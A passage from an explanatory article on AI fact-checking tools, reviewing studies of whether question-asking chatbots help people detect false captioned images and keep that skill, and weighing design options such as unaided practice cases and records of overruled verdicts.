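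Rani and colleagues looked for such an effect in their chatbot conversations. Guiding questions correlated with better unaided detection of fakes afterwards (r = 0.29). This is weak evidence because the researchers examined around 20 conversational strategies and the result only just reached statistical significance. Guiding questions correlated more strongly with accuracy before the conversations (r = 0.46), so the chatbot may have asked more questions of people who were already good at the task.

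*Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues, September 2026) is a much better test. It randomly assigned people in the United States, India and Singapore to a chatbot, a written explanation, a list of links or no correction. The false items were genuine photographs with false captions, like the Port Ellery post. The chatbot asked questions about the picture, the source and the evidence in five steps before giving a verdict. The main analysis covered about 2,200 people.

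Immediately afterwards, people who had used the chatbot told true items from false ones better than the control group did, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. The written explanation and the links had no clear effect on this ability, but all three made people slightly less willing to share false claims. The difference between the chatbot and the explanation was too small to show that questions work better.

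A week later, without help, the chatbot group had lost its advantage. Jaidka and colleagues emphasize its decline relative to the control group, which was 0.10 points on a five-point scale and could be due to chance. The chatbot group had originally gained about 0.07 points, so it ended up roughly level with people who had never received a correction. Some results from India and Singapore looked worse, and in India the decline also appeared on claims the chatbot had not discussed. Overall, the results look more like a benefit that wore off than lasting harm.

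A single conversation gives users very little teaching, and this chatbot went through all five steps every time. Jaidka and colleagues suggest demonstrating the full method once, then leaving out more steps with each new claim so that users have to supply them. Nobody has yet tested that version. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) adds that when tools prompt people to reflect, users may learn to answer a familiar prompt without thinking, and professionals who depend on prompts may lose the habit of questioning claims without them. These are arguments, not experimental findings, but they support using prompts that vary and eventually stop.

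### Designing for users who change

| Option | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Regular cases without AI help | Researchers have used them to measure skill, but these studies did not test whether they preserve it |
| Feedback on outcomes | Small gains on deepfakes people had already seen |
| A record of overruled verdicts | Untested in these studies |
| Questions before the verdict | A small immediate gain that disappeared within a week |
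| Explanations aimed at likely mistakes | Improved people's own skills, but not in a test of fact-checking |
| Help that changes with skill | Proposed, but untested in fact-checking |

Cases without AI help are worth including even if people learn nothing from them, because they show what people can still do alone. A newsroom should schedule some of them at the start of a shift, since the MIT results suggest that people may do worse right after using AI. Having fact-checkers judge each claim before seeing the AI's verdict would provide similar information on every claim, but would take much more time.

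A record of overruled verdicts would store the fact-checker's first answer, the tool's answer, the published finding and any later correction. Suppose she disagreed with the tool on 20 budget claims and 20 pictures, and was right on 15 of the budget claims but only 6 of the pictures. She should probably keep trusting her own judgment on budget claims and get a colleague's opinion before overruling the tool on pictures. With only 20 cases, her true success rate on pictures could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 54%, so the tool should display the counts and not turn them into a rule too early.

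Explanations can also target a mistake the user is likely to make. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) reports a test of explanations that contrast the AI's reasoning with a person's probable answer. These explanations improved people's own decision-making skills more than ordinary one-sided explanations did, without making decisions less accurate. A fact-checking tool might display, "You may have seen 40% in a leaflet. The accounts give 4%, and the leaflet may have lost a decimal point."

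A tool that adapts to the user's skill would start with more support and withdraw it as the user improves. *Proximal State Nudging* (2026) proposes a version of this for tasks such as performance driving, where the system balances how much the driver could learn from a situation against safety and performance. For fact-checking, the DeepMind results suggest hiding the verdict on doubtful claims from experienced users but keeping the evidence available on request.

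Knowing when to make the change is difficult. A developer would need about 900 judgements with quotations and 900 without to reliably detect a gain as large as the one quotations first brought. No individual fact-checker will make that many soon enough to be useful, so developers would have to pool results from users with similar experience. They would also have to repeat the test whenever the AI or its users had changed much.
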